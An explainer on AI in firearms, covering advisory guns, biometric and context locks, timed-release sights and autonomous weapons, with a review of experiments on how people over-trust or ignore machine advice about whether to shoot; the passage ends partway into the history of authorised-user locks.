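# AI in firearms: advice, automatic locking and autonomous firing

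## What does it mean for an AI to control a gun?

A computerised firearm is a gun whose sensors and software do or influence part of the work of firing it. The sensors may include a fingerprint reader in the grip, a camera beside the barrel or a microphone. The software uses their readings to infer, for example, who is holding the gun or what it points at, and inventors and makers often call that software artificial intelligence (AI). The press speaks of "smart guns". The Conversation's *What makes a smart gun smart?* explains that this label refers to electronic systems that let only an authorised user fire. Software can also warn the person holding the gun, block a shot at a particular target, time a shot, or fire with nobody touching the trigger.

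Not all of these systems exist yet. The Colorado company Biofire announced in August 2024 that it had shipped its first 9mm pistols with a biometric lock, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). US Marines have held live-fire training with a rifle sight that keeps the weapon from firing until its computer has calculated the shot, as We Are The Mighty's *SMASH2000* reports. The Bullfrog, a machine gun that targets and shoots drones by itself, has been tested under US Army contracts, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* (2025). Guns that examine a target and block an unlawful shot have so far appeared in patents and policy proposals.

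### The steps of a shot

A shot at a person or an object involves six steps. Someone or something must detect the target, identify it, decide to shoot, aim, and release the shot by setting off the cartridge. The sixth step is stopping, and whoever has that power can call off the shot at any time before the release.

With an ordinary gun, the holder, meaning the person who has the gun in hand or operates it, performs all six. The mechanism contributes only at the release, when the trigger pull frees a spring-driven part that strikes the cartridge, and it makes no checks. A manual safety catch can block the trigger, but the holder puts it on and takes it off, so no one else is involved.

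Software can take over any of these steps without the others. The table shows who or what performs each step in an ordinary gun and in four computerised designs.

| Step | Ordinary gun | Advisory gun | Automatic lock | Timed release | Autonomous firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Holder | Holder, with software's help | Holder | Holder | Software |
| Identify | Holder | Holder, with software's help | Holder; in some locks, software too | Holder | Software |
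| Decide | Holder | Holder | Holder, subject to a software veto | Holder | Software |
| Aim | Holder | Holder | Holder | Holder and software | Software |
| Release | Holder | Holder | Holder | Software, after the holder's trigger pull | Software |
| Stop | Holder | Holder | Holder or software | Holder, if letting go of the trigger cancels the shot | A human supervisor, if there is one |

### Four designs and their rules

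Each design has a short rule for when a loaded, working gun fires. In these rules, H means the holder pulls the trigger, A means the software permits or chooses the shot, and S means a human stops the system.

- An ordinary gun fires if H.
- An advisory gun fires if H.
- A gun with an automatic lock fires if H and A.
- A timed-release gun fires if H and A.
- An autonomous gun fires if A and not S.

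An advisory gun has software that warns or recommends but can neither block nor fire a shot. It might vibrate, show a light or speak. Its rule is the same as an ordinary gun's because the advice doesn't affect the mechanism. The advice can do good or harm only by changing H. A warning prevents a shot only if the holder receives it before pulling the trigger and acts on it. The rule doesn't cover whether people act on such warnings, so that has to be tested by experiment.

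An automatic lock uses software to stop a gun from firing even when the holder pulls the trigger. *Smart-gun locking and unlocking systems and methods* (2022), a US patent, defines a locked gun as "inoperable to fire" and an unlocked gun as "operable to fire". Unlocking the gun only makes it able to fire, and the holder still has to pull the trigger.

The software in an authorised-user lock checks who is holding the gun. Greene's *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies*, a report for the US National Institute of Justice, covers token-based versions, in which the user carries an object that unlocks the gun, and biometric versions, which recognise the user's body. A context lock responds to the place, the target or the holder's apparent intent. *Firearm safety control system* (Mann, 2024) is a patent for a context lock with a camera, image-recognition software that classifies the target, AI software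 and a mechanism that disables the gun.

Under a timed release, the holder chooses the target and approves the shot, and the computer picks the moment to fire. The company Smart Shooter says that a shooter using its SMASH sight selects a target in the sight, commits and pulls the trigger, and the fire-control computer then chooses "the optimum moment to fire". In practice, the computer waits until it calculates that the round will hit.

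In autonomous firing, software initiates a shot without a human pulling the trigger for it. A human may still have a supervised stop, which is the power to halt a system that would otherwise fire by itself. A gun on a remote turret that fires when an operator presses a button is not firing autonomously, however far away the operator is, because the button press serves as the trigger pull.

The rules show how these designs differ when the human does nothing. Nobody pulls a trigger or presses a stop button, so H and S are both false. The ordinary gun, the advisory gun, the lock and the timed release do not fire, but the autonomous gun fires whenever A is true. A supervisor of the autonomous gun who is asleep, distracted or slow to understand the screen therefore has the same effect on the outcome as one who approves. Somebody did switch the system on and choose where to point it, which is not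 a decision about this shot, though it may matter a great deal for blame.

Under these rules, a lock can only prevent shots, because every shot that satisfies "H and A" also satisfies "H". With the same trigger pulls, a locking gun therefore fires no more often than an ordinary one. Zaid Al-Ali relies on this property in Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), which proposes guns that cannot fire at blatantly illegal targets. He writes that such a gun partly removes agency from the user without supplanting it. His description fits the rule, but it assumes that the trigger pulls stay the same. A holder who expects the gun to catch mistakes may pull the trigger more readily, and a lock that sometimes fails could then let through shots that a more careful holder would not have attempted. This is overtrust, which means relying on a machine's advice, or here its veto, more than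 its accuracy warrants.

A lock and a timed release both follow the rule "H and A", but the holder acts last with a lock and the computer acts last with a timed release, so the two guns would feel quite different to the holder. Suppose the holder pulls the trigger at time *t*. A locking gun fires at *t* if A is true at *t*; if A is false, nothing happens and the holder must pull again. A timed-release gun fires at the first moment from *t* onwards when A is true, unless the holder has cancelled by then.

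The same mechanism can fit the description of both a context lock and a timed release. We Are The Mighty describes the SMASH sight as not letting the weapon fire until it has done its calculation, which sounds like a lock, while the maker stresses that the computer chooses the moment. US patent 12540785, from February 2026, is even harder to classify. Its claim, reprinted in part by Gun Claims (2026), a website that reprints firearm patents, describes a "safety line" across a target at or below a set percentage of its height. The system lets the gun fire only when the round would land in a chosen region below that line. This is a context lock if the holder has to pull the trigger again once the aim is good, but a timed release if the holder can keep the trigger back and sweep the muzzle until the gun fires.

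### How a lock goes wrong

Software infers A from imperfect readings, so A will sometimes be false when it should be true, or true when it should be false. The lock may then block a shot it should have allowed (a false lock) or allow a shot it should have blocked (a missed lock).

The National Academies' *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* (2005) called reliability a basic tenet of gun ownership, meaning that a gun must fire when its owner wants it to and must not fire otherwise. An authorised-user lock can fail either requirement. A false lock stops the owner from firing the gun, and a missed lock lets a thief or a child fire it.

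The tenet does not suit a context lock, which is meant to block some shots that the owner wants to fire. The standard for a correct decision must therefore be something other than the owner's wish, such as the law or the policy of whoever controls the building. People who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about what that standard requires, so counting a context lock's errors is a less technical task than counting those of a fingerprint lock.

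Adjusting the software's caution cannot eliminate both missed locks and false locks. If a designer requires stronger evidence before the gun unlocks, there will be fewer missed locks but more false ones. Better sensors can reduce both, but Al-Ali accepts that target recognition will still make mistakes because of a person's height or posture, poor light, or a partly hidden target. He argues that society already tolerates such errors in vehicles, and he cites automatic emergency braking as a case where a machine overrides a human for safety. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a car that brakes by mistake usually just stops in the road, while a gun that locks by mistake may leave its holder facing an attacker.

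The designer must also choose what the gun does when the electronics fail. Gun Claims (2026) reprints a method from US patent 12638258, of May 2026, in which the gun starts locked. Sensors on the grip collect biometric data, the system determines the user's mental state, and a transmitter sends a report to a remote device over Bluetooth. The trigger unlocks after an authorisation comes back. If the sensors, the radio link or the remote device failed, the gun would therefore not fire, whatever the user's mental state.

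### One scene under each design

Suppose a householder wakes at night, hears somebody moving downstairs and takes a loaded pistol from the bedside. The person is her brother, who has let himself in with a spare key, but when she sees him in the dark hall she mistakes him for a burglar.

With an ordinary pistol, she alone controls whether the gun fires. If she pulls the trigger and kills her brother, her error was misidentifying him. Her aim and her decision to fire may both have been sound given what she believed.

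An advisory gun gives her one more chance to correct that belief. Its camera or microphone might pick up something she missed, and she might feel the grip vibrate or hear a warning that the person could be a family member. The gun still fires if she pulls the trigger anyway, or if the warning comes half a second too late. Less obviously, if the software fails to recognise him and gives no warning, she may take the silence as confirmation that he is a stranger.

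An authorised-user lock does not protect the brother. She is the owner, so the gun recognises her, A is true, and the gun fires. The lock worked as its designer intended. It would have helped if the brother, or a real burglar, had wrestled the pistol away from her. The Conversation argues more generally that the different ways a gun can wrongly fire call for fundamentally different safety systems.

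A context lock might save him, but only if it examines the target. A lock based on location would allow the shot because the gun is inside its owner's house. One based on mental state would presumably detect that the woman is frightened, but she would be just as frightened of a burglar. A lock that examines the target could distinguish the brother from a burglar, but it would have to do so in a dark hall, within a second or two, from a partial view. If it failed to recognise him, the result would be a missed lock and he would be hit. It could also mistake a real armed burglar for a relative, a false lock that would leave her without a working gun.

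A timed release could make her mistake worse. She selects the figure and pulls the trigger, and the computer fires when it calculates a hit. In this design, A is a judgement about geometry, not about who the target is, so it doesn't correct her mistaken belief, and her brother loses the chance that she would have missed. The delay might help him if he speaks before the gun fires and if letting go of the trigger cancels the shot.

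Autonomous firing would require a fixed gun that monitors the hall. This is hypothetical for a private house; the Bullfrog is a weapon against drones. If the software classes the brother as an intruder and nobody stops it, the gun fires, even if the householder is asleep. To save him, she would have to learn that the system had selected a target, realise who it was and reach the stop control before the gun fired. Her hesitation can therefore kill him, whereas with the other designs he survives if she hesitates.

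The scene also shows how much the phrase "H and A" leaves out. A fingerprint lock, a target-recognising lock and a timed release all require approval from both the holder and the software, but the brother's chances vary widely among them because A stands for a different test in each.

### Two designs on paper

A maker can choose how much control to give the AI, because the technology doesn't require any particular degree. Two documents, eleven years apart, explicitly describe this as a choice.

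*Wireless-Delimited Secure Zones with Encrypted Attribute-Based Broadcast for Safe Firearms* (Portnoi and Shen, 2014) describes a conceptual gun with three modes. In Off mode, the electronics do nothing and the gun is purely mechanical. In Advisory Mode, the software warns of unsafe situations. In Full Lock, it can also operate a lock that prevents firing. In the notation above, Off and Advisory both follow the rule "fires if H", and Full Lock follows "fires if H and A". Switching from Advisory Mode to Full Lock takes only a change of setting, through software or a PIN panel, with no change to the hardware.

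The two computer scientists, then at the University of Delaware, included a microphone in their design to detect screams or shouted commands. A front camera helps to detect invalid targets, and a rear camera can identify the owner. Pressure sensors in the handle recognise the user's grip, and accelerometers detect shaking that does not fit proper handling. The gun warns the user through a vibration or change of texture in the handle and a coloured light near the user's line of sight.

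The gun also receives radio messages from what the paper calls Secure Zones. For example, a transmitter in a courthouse might broadcast an encrypted message containing the building's firearms policy. Each gun holds a secret key that encodes attributes of the weapon and its owner. A hunter's key might cover open hunting areas and shooting ranges, while a court guard's key might cover the court and shooting ranges. The messages use attribute-based encryption, which builds the policy into the encryption as a function *f*. A key with the attribute set *a* can decrypt the message only if *f*(*a*) = 1. The guard's gun can decrypt the courthouse message, so the software treats the gun as safe to operate there. The hunter's gun can't decrypt it, so its warnings come on. Because the gun only receives messages, it uses less battery power and doesn't have to transmit its identity to the building.

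Under this arrangement, some errors would be harmless in one mode and serious in another. The software gives the same alert for an expired key, an invalid message and a gun that really is in a forbidden place. An expired key gives a guard a needless vibration in Advisory Mode, but in Full Lock it would presumably wrongly lock the gun.

Portnoi and Shen did not think that engineers should move to Full Lock on their own. They wrote that society and the law must agree before firearms can lock themselves, and that self-locking guns and ordinary guns should ideally not coexist, because people with ordinary guns would have an unfair advantage. They offered the three modes as a short-term answer, but it is incomplete because a holder who is free to select Off can escape the lock. Full Lock restrains a holder only if someone else controls the setting. Portnoi and Shen proposed these modes but built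 no gun that had them, and their initial experiments concerned the key system and simulated users moving through zones.

US patent 12467704, granted on 11 November 2025, combines the warning and the lock in a single process. Gun Claims' *Smart-gun artificial intelligence systems and methods* (2025) reprints the abstract and claim 1, the first of the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. The system in that claim collects the gun's orientation, its configuration (including whether the safety is on and how the gun is loaded) and audio recorded by a microphone on the gun. It uses AI to determine one or more states of the gun and of the user, and from these a "real-time safety level". It then puts the gun on safety, or otherwise prevents it from firing, without action by any human.

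The system then writes a prompt from the safety level and the inferred states, sends it to a remote large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and has the gun play the reply in a synthesised voice with "a persona or character". Under the claim, the language model words the remark, but the lock does not have to wait for the reply. This is sensible, because a lock that depended on a remote server would be only as fast and reliable as the connection.

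Every change to the gun specified in claim 1 makes it less able to fire, and no step fires a shot. The claim therefore describes a lock that can speak and does not extend to autonomous firing. It leaves open whether the user can take the safety off again by hand. If the user can, the lock amounts to a forceful warning, since the user still decides whether to fire after a brief delay and a deliberate movement. If the user cannot, the software determines whether the gun works, based on what it has inferred from a microphone and a few other readings.

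An inventor can patent an invention without ever building it, so the market gives a better idea of what works well enough to sell. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board approves handguns for sale in the state. Its *2025 MD HRB Annual Report on Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025) named the Biofire pistol, which the board had approved in December 2024, as the first and only handgun with personalised technology available in Maryland. The board did not expect the technology to become widely available in the near future.

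## Does advice from a gun change what its holder does?

An advisory gun's warnings matter only if they change what the holder does. They can fail when the holder trusts them too much (overtrust) or ignores good advice (disuse). Disuse typically occurs when a technology is new or has not performed as its users expected, according to Kogler's *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003).

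Whether a holder should follow the advice depends on how accurate it is compared with the holder's own judgement. Suppose a target is either an enemy or a civilian. The holder judges correctly with probability *p*, the software with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the software is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

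When the holder and the software disagree, the software is right more than half the time only if its accuracy, *q*, is greater than the holder's, *p*. If the holder is right 72% of the time and the software 90%, the software is right in 78% of their disagreements, and a holder who never changes their mind shows disuse. If the software guesses at random, it is right in only 28% of them, and a holder who gives way shows overtrust. In practice, the holder seldom knows either accuracy rate.

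Someone who thinks killing a friend is far worse than sparing an enemy should heed a gun's warning not to shoot even if such warnings are usually wrong, and should demand much better evidence before following its advice to shoot.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to advice that is no better than chance. Participants fired simulated drone missiles rather than guns, but their choice was much like the one an advisory gun presents, because each participant formed a view of a target, received a machine's assessment of it and then decided whether to shoot.

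In Experiment 1, 135 undergraduates each decided whether to fire on 12 simulated sites. The researchers told participants that some sites held violent enemies and others civilian allies, and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. Sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not keep everyone safe by never firing.

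At each site, a participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one at a time, for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or allies and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

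A humanoid robot then gave its own answer. Some participants sat opposite a life-sized robot and others saw an animated version on a screen. The robot had told participants that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs. Participants did not know that it could not process the images and was programmed to agree with half of their first answers and disagree with the rest, whether or not the answers were correct. After hearing the robot, they classified the photograph again, heard whether the robot agreed with their new answer, and chose whether to fire a missile.

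When the robot agreed, participants kept their identification in 98.8% of cases. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. They reversed the decision to kill in 61.9% of cases, meaning that they fired at a site they had first classed as civilian or held fire at one they had first classed as enemy. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, so the task was difficult but within their ability. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%. The robot's physical presence in the room made no detectable difference.

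The people who changed their life-or-death answer when the robot disagreed were already unsure. Their confidence averaged 49 out of 100 before they switched and 48 afterwards. Those who kept their answer started at an average of 66 and lost about nine points. This is a problem for designers of advisory guns, because the advice is meant to help unsure holders, who are also the least able to tell whether it is any good.

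Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than "ally" to "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may therefore be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to refrain. A gun that only warns against shooting gives the kind of advice that participants followed more readily. That would help a holder who has mistaken a relative for a burglar, but would make a false warning more dangerous to a holder who really is under attack.

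People might defer to a machine without believing it is right. To check this, the researchers asked participants afterwards how intelligent the robot had seemed. Those who rated it more intelligent reversed their decisions more often when it disagreed, which suggests that they deferred at least partly because of a misplaced belief in its competence.

### Does it matter whether the gun sounds human?

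The patented gun described above speaks through a persona. Experiment 2 bears on whether a humanlike voice makes overtrust worse. Holbrook and colleagues repeated the task online with 423 adults in the United States and gave each of them one of three virtual advisers. The first was the animated humanoid from Experiment 1. The second was a plain machine with cameras, which spoke in the same voice and reacted to the participant's choices in the same words. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but during the task it showed its answers only in a text box.

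Participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of cases when the humanoid disagreed with them, 68.9% when the talking machine did, and 65.1% when the text box did. Conversation made a small difference, and the human face and body had no visible further effect. Across all three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the adviser disagreed, which is worse than guessing. Participants reversed their decisions to kill in 66.7% of those cases.

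On these figures, plain text produces almost all of the effect, and a persona would add a few percentage points. A designer could not prevent overtrust just by removing the voice. Participants had received no evidence that the adviser was any good, but on a scale from 1 to 5 they rated its ability at this particular task at 3.78 and their own at 2.85.

Confidence did fall further among people who resisted the humanoid, by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 7.1 points among those who resisted the text box. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may trust a humanlike machine more when the question is social, such as what another person intends. A gun's advice on whether a stranger was hostile would address that kind of question.

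### How far this carries over to a gun

The experiments show that people readily accept bad advice, but because the robot's advice was random, they cannot show whether people also accept good advice. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, the same willingness to switch would have improved accuracy. The 58.3% figure therefore measures how much an adviser influences unsure people, and that influence could either save lives or lead to deaths.

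Participants also never learned which of their answers were correct, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. This may be realistic for an emergency, since most gun owners will rarely or never fire at a person and will have no record of past emergencies to judge the software by. But an owner would notice false warnings at a shooting range, and might end up ignoring the gun altogether.

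Participants sat at a screen, had no deadline for their decisions and were not trained shooters. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military target identification and was not particularly stressful. They think stress might make people more likely to treat a machine as humanlike and to trust it, but they did not test this. A gun holder with half a second to act might equally fail to take in the advice.

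To reduce overtrust, Holbrook and colleagues propose "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Such steps reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. For life-or-death choices, the researchers suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request, but they tested neither. The case for deliberating first is weaker here, because participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Advice on request suits a gun better, and several military devices already work that way.

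### Twelve soldiers and a rifle that answers "friend"

A combat identification aid identifies a possible target as friendly or unknown. The soldier points the weapon and sends a coded query, for example by laser. If the person in the sights wears a working transponder, it returns a coded signal that identifies them as a friend. If no valid signal comes back, the device shows "unknown". The soldier still decides whether to fire, so a rifle with such an aid is an advisory gun.

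Kogler tested a simulated aid with live ammunition at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16A2 rifles at man-sized targets that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. In each run, ten targets wore tiger-stripe camouflage to mark them as threats, and five wore the standard US Army pattern of the time to mark them as friends. Kogler told the soldiers to shoot every threat on sight and to minimise hits on friends and non-combatants.

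A soldier queried a target by pressing a switch on the rifle, and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset. Each soldier completed runs with no aid, with an aid that identified every friend, and with one that identified three of the five friends and reported the other two as "unknown". Kogler called the last aid 60% reliable. That aid never identified a threat as a friend. The soldiers also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with 2% being close to dusk.

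The table gives the number of friendly targets that the soldiers fired on, adding up Kogler's results for all twelve.

| Light through the goggles | Friendly targets presented | No aid | 60% aid | 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 60 | 41 | 17 | 0 |
| All | 180 | 83 | 38 | 0 |

The perfect aid eliminated friendly fire, even when the soldiers could barely see, and nobody overrode a "friend" reply. This is the clearest evidence that advice from a gun can improve what its holder does. The imperfect aid also greatly reduced friendly fire when soldiers wore the darkest goggles. With the clearest goggles, friendly fire fell from 20 to 9, a drop too small to be statistically significant with twelve soldiers.

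In Kogler's experiment, soldiers failed to engage about one threat in ten, and the aid made no significant difference to that rate. It didn't slow their reactions either. They first fired at a threat after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 seconds without one, even though a query took 1.9 seconds on average. Kogler infers that the aid shortened the decision by about as much time as the query took. Soldiers who decide faster because of advice from a headset may also examine the target less carefully, but the experiment did not measure that.

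Kogler attributes the friendly fire under the 60% aid partly to misuse, the usual term in this literature for over-reliance. In the darkest goggles, the soldiers reported relying mainly on the aid, and they fired on friends that it had labelled "unknown". A milder reading is also possible. Each run with this aid contained two unidentified friends, and no soldier shot more than two friends in such a run. If all 38 friends who were shot had been labelled "unknown", the soldiers fired on 53% of the 72 unidentified friends. Without any aid, they had fired on 46% of friends. The aid seems to have protected the friends it identified and left the others in roughly the same danger as before, perhaps slightly more.

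### Why "unknown" is hard to use

In Kogler's experiment, a "friend" reply was always correct and led directly to a decision. An "unknown" reply was much less informative, because the absence of a friendly signal may mean an enemy, a neutral person, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken (Bryant and Smith, 2011, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*).

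How much "unknown" should worry a soldier depends on who is around. Let *f* be the proportion of possible targets who are friends and *r* the proportion of friends that the aid identifies. Assume, as in Kogler's test, that it never identifies anyone else as a friend. Then the chance that an "unknown" target is a friend is

*f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)].

In Kogler's runs, one third of the targets were friends and the weaker aid identified 60% of them, so one in six of the targets it marked "unknown" was a friend. A soldier who could see nothing and fired at every "unknown" would have hit ten threats and two friends. It is hard to say whether that soldier, under orders to shoot every threat, trusted the aid too much or simply followed instructions.

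If soldiers use the same device where nine out of ten people are friends, the chance that an "unknown" is a friend rises to 78%, even though the device works as before. A soldier who learned on the first range that "unknown" nearly always means an enemy would be dangerously wrong to assume the same here.

This also makes an aid's reliability hard to describe to its user. Kogler's weaker aid was "60% reliable" because it identified three out of five friends. If "unknown" counts as the right reply for a threat, the aid was right for 13 of 15 targets, or 87%. A "friend" reply was right 100% of the time, and an "unknown" target was a threat 83% of the time. The soldiers heard the 60% figure, but they needed the 83% figure when the reply was "unknown".

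The reply would be even less informative for a civilian. Combat identification aids work by marking friends in advance, and the brother in the dark hall wears no transponder, so the aid would give the same reply for him as for a burglar. A gun meant to warn about relatives or bystanders would have to recognise them without their cooperation.

### Old information

Bryant and Smith, working for Canada's defence research agency, compared a rifle-mounted aid for identifying friends with a hand-held one. Their 24 volunteers played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a simulation adapted from a commercial computer game. Figures appeared one at a time, and participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could tell the two apart by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the rifle was raised. Each participant played with no aid, with a rifle-mounted box that lit up blue when they queried a friend,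 and with a hand-held map that showed friends as blue dots.

Both aids led participants to shoot a larger proportion of enemies and a smaller proportion of friends. The two devices did not differ significantly on either measure. Conditions were favourable, however, because the simulation contained only friends and enemies, and every friend produced a signal, so a box that stayed dark always meant an enemy. If civilians had been walking past the checkpoint, a dark box could also have meant a civilian.

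In a second experiment, with another 24 volunteers, Bryant and Smith delayed the dots on the map by 10 seconds in two of the four blocks of trials. Participants shot significantly more friends in both of those blocks than in the blocks with a live map, while the proportion of enemies they shot did not change significantly. The delay also made them more inclined to shoot overall. A plausible explanation is that a friend walked into view before his dot had moved there, and participants took the empty spot on the map as a sign that he was an enemy. A gun that is supposed to warn about relatives poses the same hazard, because its holder may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the person in view is not a relative.

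### Does it help to tell people about the flaws?

Telling participants how good the advice was made no measurable difference in Bryant and Smith's experiment. In one of the two delayed blocks, they told participants that the dots were 10 seconds old, and participants shot about as many friends as they had without the warning. The warned block always came after the unwarned one, so participants had also had practice with the faulty map by then, which should have made the warning look more effective than it was.

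The warning did little because knowing that a dot is 10 seconds old does not tell anyone where the friend is now. To correct for the delay, a participant would have had to work out each friend's current position from an estimate of his speed and direction, while deciding whether to fire. A warning about a flaw is more useful when it comes with something the person can do about it, such as ignoring the map when figures are moving.

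Before each run, the soldiers in Kogler's experiment were told how reliable the aid was, and afterwards they reported how much they had relied on it and how much on their own eyes. They gave their eyes about 10 percentage points more weight when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was perfect, but the difference was not statistically significant. The amount of light had a much larger effect. When the soldiers could not see, they relied on the aid almost regardless of how reliable they knew it to be. Because all of them were told the aid's reliability, the experiment can't show what they would have done without knowing it.

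In an earlier laboratory study with similar results, Dzindolet and colleagues showed college students pictures of military terrain and asked them whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated detector. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, down to 60%. According to Kogler's summary, over-reliance was more common than under-reliance even when the detector was poor, and the students were not especially sensitive to how reliable it was. Holbrook's robot had also warned everyone that it could be wrong.

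Information about reliability may still be useful. Participants in these experiments received a general statement and had to work out what it meant for the target in front of them. The software could instead estimate how likely its advice about that particular target is to be correct.

### Showing the software's doubt

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment on this question with 36 active-duty US soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier down a city street, starting 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to classify it as friendly or enemy. The camouflage ranged from a purely friendly pattern to a purely enemy one, with blends of the two in between. Soldiers also had to watch the nearby windows for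 a civilian.

In one block of trials, the display drew only a box around the figure. In the others, it added a threat estimate from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy), shown either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure came closer. The researchers expected the estimate to improve the soldiers' decisions and the dots to work best, because people tend to understand "eight out of ten" more easily than a percentage.

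Researchers found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. Distance mattered more, with soldiers misclassifying 40% of figures that started far away and 30% of those that started nearby.

The threat estimate seemed to change which mistakes soldiers made. When the camouflage was clear, soldiers were normally slow to call anyone an enemy, a habit the researchers trace to training against friendly fire. They kept this caution for nearby figures under every display, but lost it for distant figures when the estimate was on screen. When a soldier called a distant figure an enemy, the estimated chance of error was 18% with the box alone, 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. These percentages are rough. The plausible range for the box alone, 6% to 34%, overlaps heavily with the range for the dots, 20% to 47%.

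Gardony and colleagues interpret the pattern as increased trust in the display when the target is hard to see. If they are right, displaying the software's uncertainty did not stop soldiers from relying on it. They relied on it most when the target was far away, which was also when its estimate was least accurate. Kogler's soldiers had likewise relied more on their headsets when wearing dark goggles, and Holbrook's participants had deferred most often when they were unsure. The result is more convincing because it appeared in three quite different tasks.

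A gun that gives advice would therefore influence its holder most in the dark, at a distance and during confusion, when cameras often work poorly too. If a designer tests the software in good light and finds that owners calmly weigh its warnings against what they can see, the designer will still know little about how owners would respond to those warnings at night.

### Red light, green light at Fort Benning

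In 2020, soldiers at Fort Benning in Georgia tried out Safe Shoot, an Israeli device that fits on a rifle barrel. It calculates its position and the barrel's direction, and shares both with other nearby devices over a wireless network. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, a red light comes on when the soldier aims dangerously close to another user, even one behind a wall or trees. A green light means there is no such warning. There is also an optional buzzer. The company said the device never prevents a shot.

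The exercise showed why soldiers might not use such a device at all, though it did not measure how many mistakes the lights prevented. One visiting British section leader said, "When I'm in contact, it's the last thing on my mind." He added that the light was almost impossible to see in daylight, and that soldiers should know where their teammates are and never fire without identifying the target. Another British soldier found the device too bulky. The American soldiers were keener. One squad leader said he and his men found the extra protection helpful, though one US soldier said the device worked very well until it fell off.

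Laboratory experiments mostly leave out disuse that occurs because people don't notice the advice. Holbrook's participants could hardly fail to notice a robot that turned towards them and spoke. On a rifle, the advice competes with noise, fear and everything else the holder has to watch, so the holder may not notice a warning. British and American soldiers both said they would rather have the function inside the gunsight, where they are already looking.

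Safe Shoot's coverage was also incomplete. It depended on satellite positioning, which failed inside the mock village's concrete buildings, and there were too few devices for everyone. After one assault, an observer told a squad that its machine gunner, who had no Safe Shoot, might have shot some of his own side.

These gaps make the green light harder to interpret than the red one. Red means that another user is close to the line of fire, while green means only that the network has found no user there. The light can therefore be green when the gun is aimed at a civilian, a surrendering enemy or a soldier who was not issued a device. A soldier who reads green as permission to fire is treating a lack of information as advice to shoot. The company's chief executive, Amir Nadan, told Breaking Defense that the device gives soldiers more freedom by "eliminating the need to hesitate". That is a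 reasonable aim if all friendly forces are on the network, but hesitation may be the only protection for any who are not.

### A mistaken holder and one who means to kill

In all of the experiments, participants wanted to get the answer right. Kogler's soldiers did not want to shoot friends, and Holbrook's participants did not want to kill civilians. They lacked a fact about the target, and the advice appeared to supply it. In that situation, a true "friend" signal can be extremely effective, as Kogler's column of zeros shows.

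The householder in the dark hall is in the same position. She wants to stop a burglar without hurting her brother. If the gun warned her in time that the figure might be a relative, she would have a reason of her own to lower it. The evidence suggests that she would be quite likely to heed the warning, especially if she was unsure of what she had seen, and that she would also be quite likely to heed a false one.

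Now suppose she knows the target is her brother and intends to kill him. An advisory gun can affect the shot only by correcting a mistake about the target, and she has made none. She can ignore the light, and if the buzzer has a switch like the one on Safe Shoot, she can turn it off.

Someone who grabs a gun during a quarrel may not have decided whether to shoot, and a voice or a vibration might interrupt them long enough to reconsider. Holbrook's participants followed the advice more often when they were less confident, but they were unsure which symbol they had seen, which is different from being unsure whether to kill. In none of these experiments did participants have to resist a wish to shoot somebody they had correctly identified, so we can't estimate from them how often a warning would stop such a shot. The software can stop a holder who has made up their mind only by acting on the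 gun's mechanism.

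## How does a gun lock itself against the wrong user?

The authorised-user lock, which checks only who is holding the gun, is the one kind of automatic lock that has reached the handgun market.

American research on such locks began in 1994, when Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, started looking for a way to stop attackers from shooting police officers with the officers' own pistols. The National Institute of Justice spent more than $11.1 million on prototypes between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to Greene. Colt, Smith & Wesson and FN Manufacturing took part, but none brought a locking gun to market.

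### From the grip to the trigger

Colt's prototype pistol of 2000, for example, checked for a transceiver on the user's wrist. When the user gripped the gun, a switch in the handle made it send a signal to the transceiver, which sent back a code. Software in the gun compared that code with a short list of authorised codes. If it found a match, a miniature motor removed a block from the trigger mechanism. The check took half a second, twice as long as Colt had wanted.

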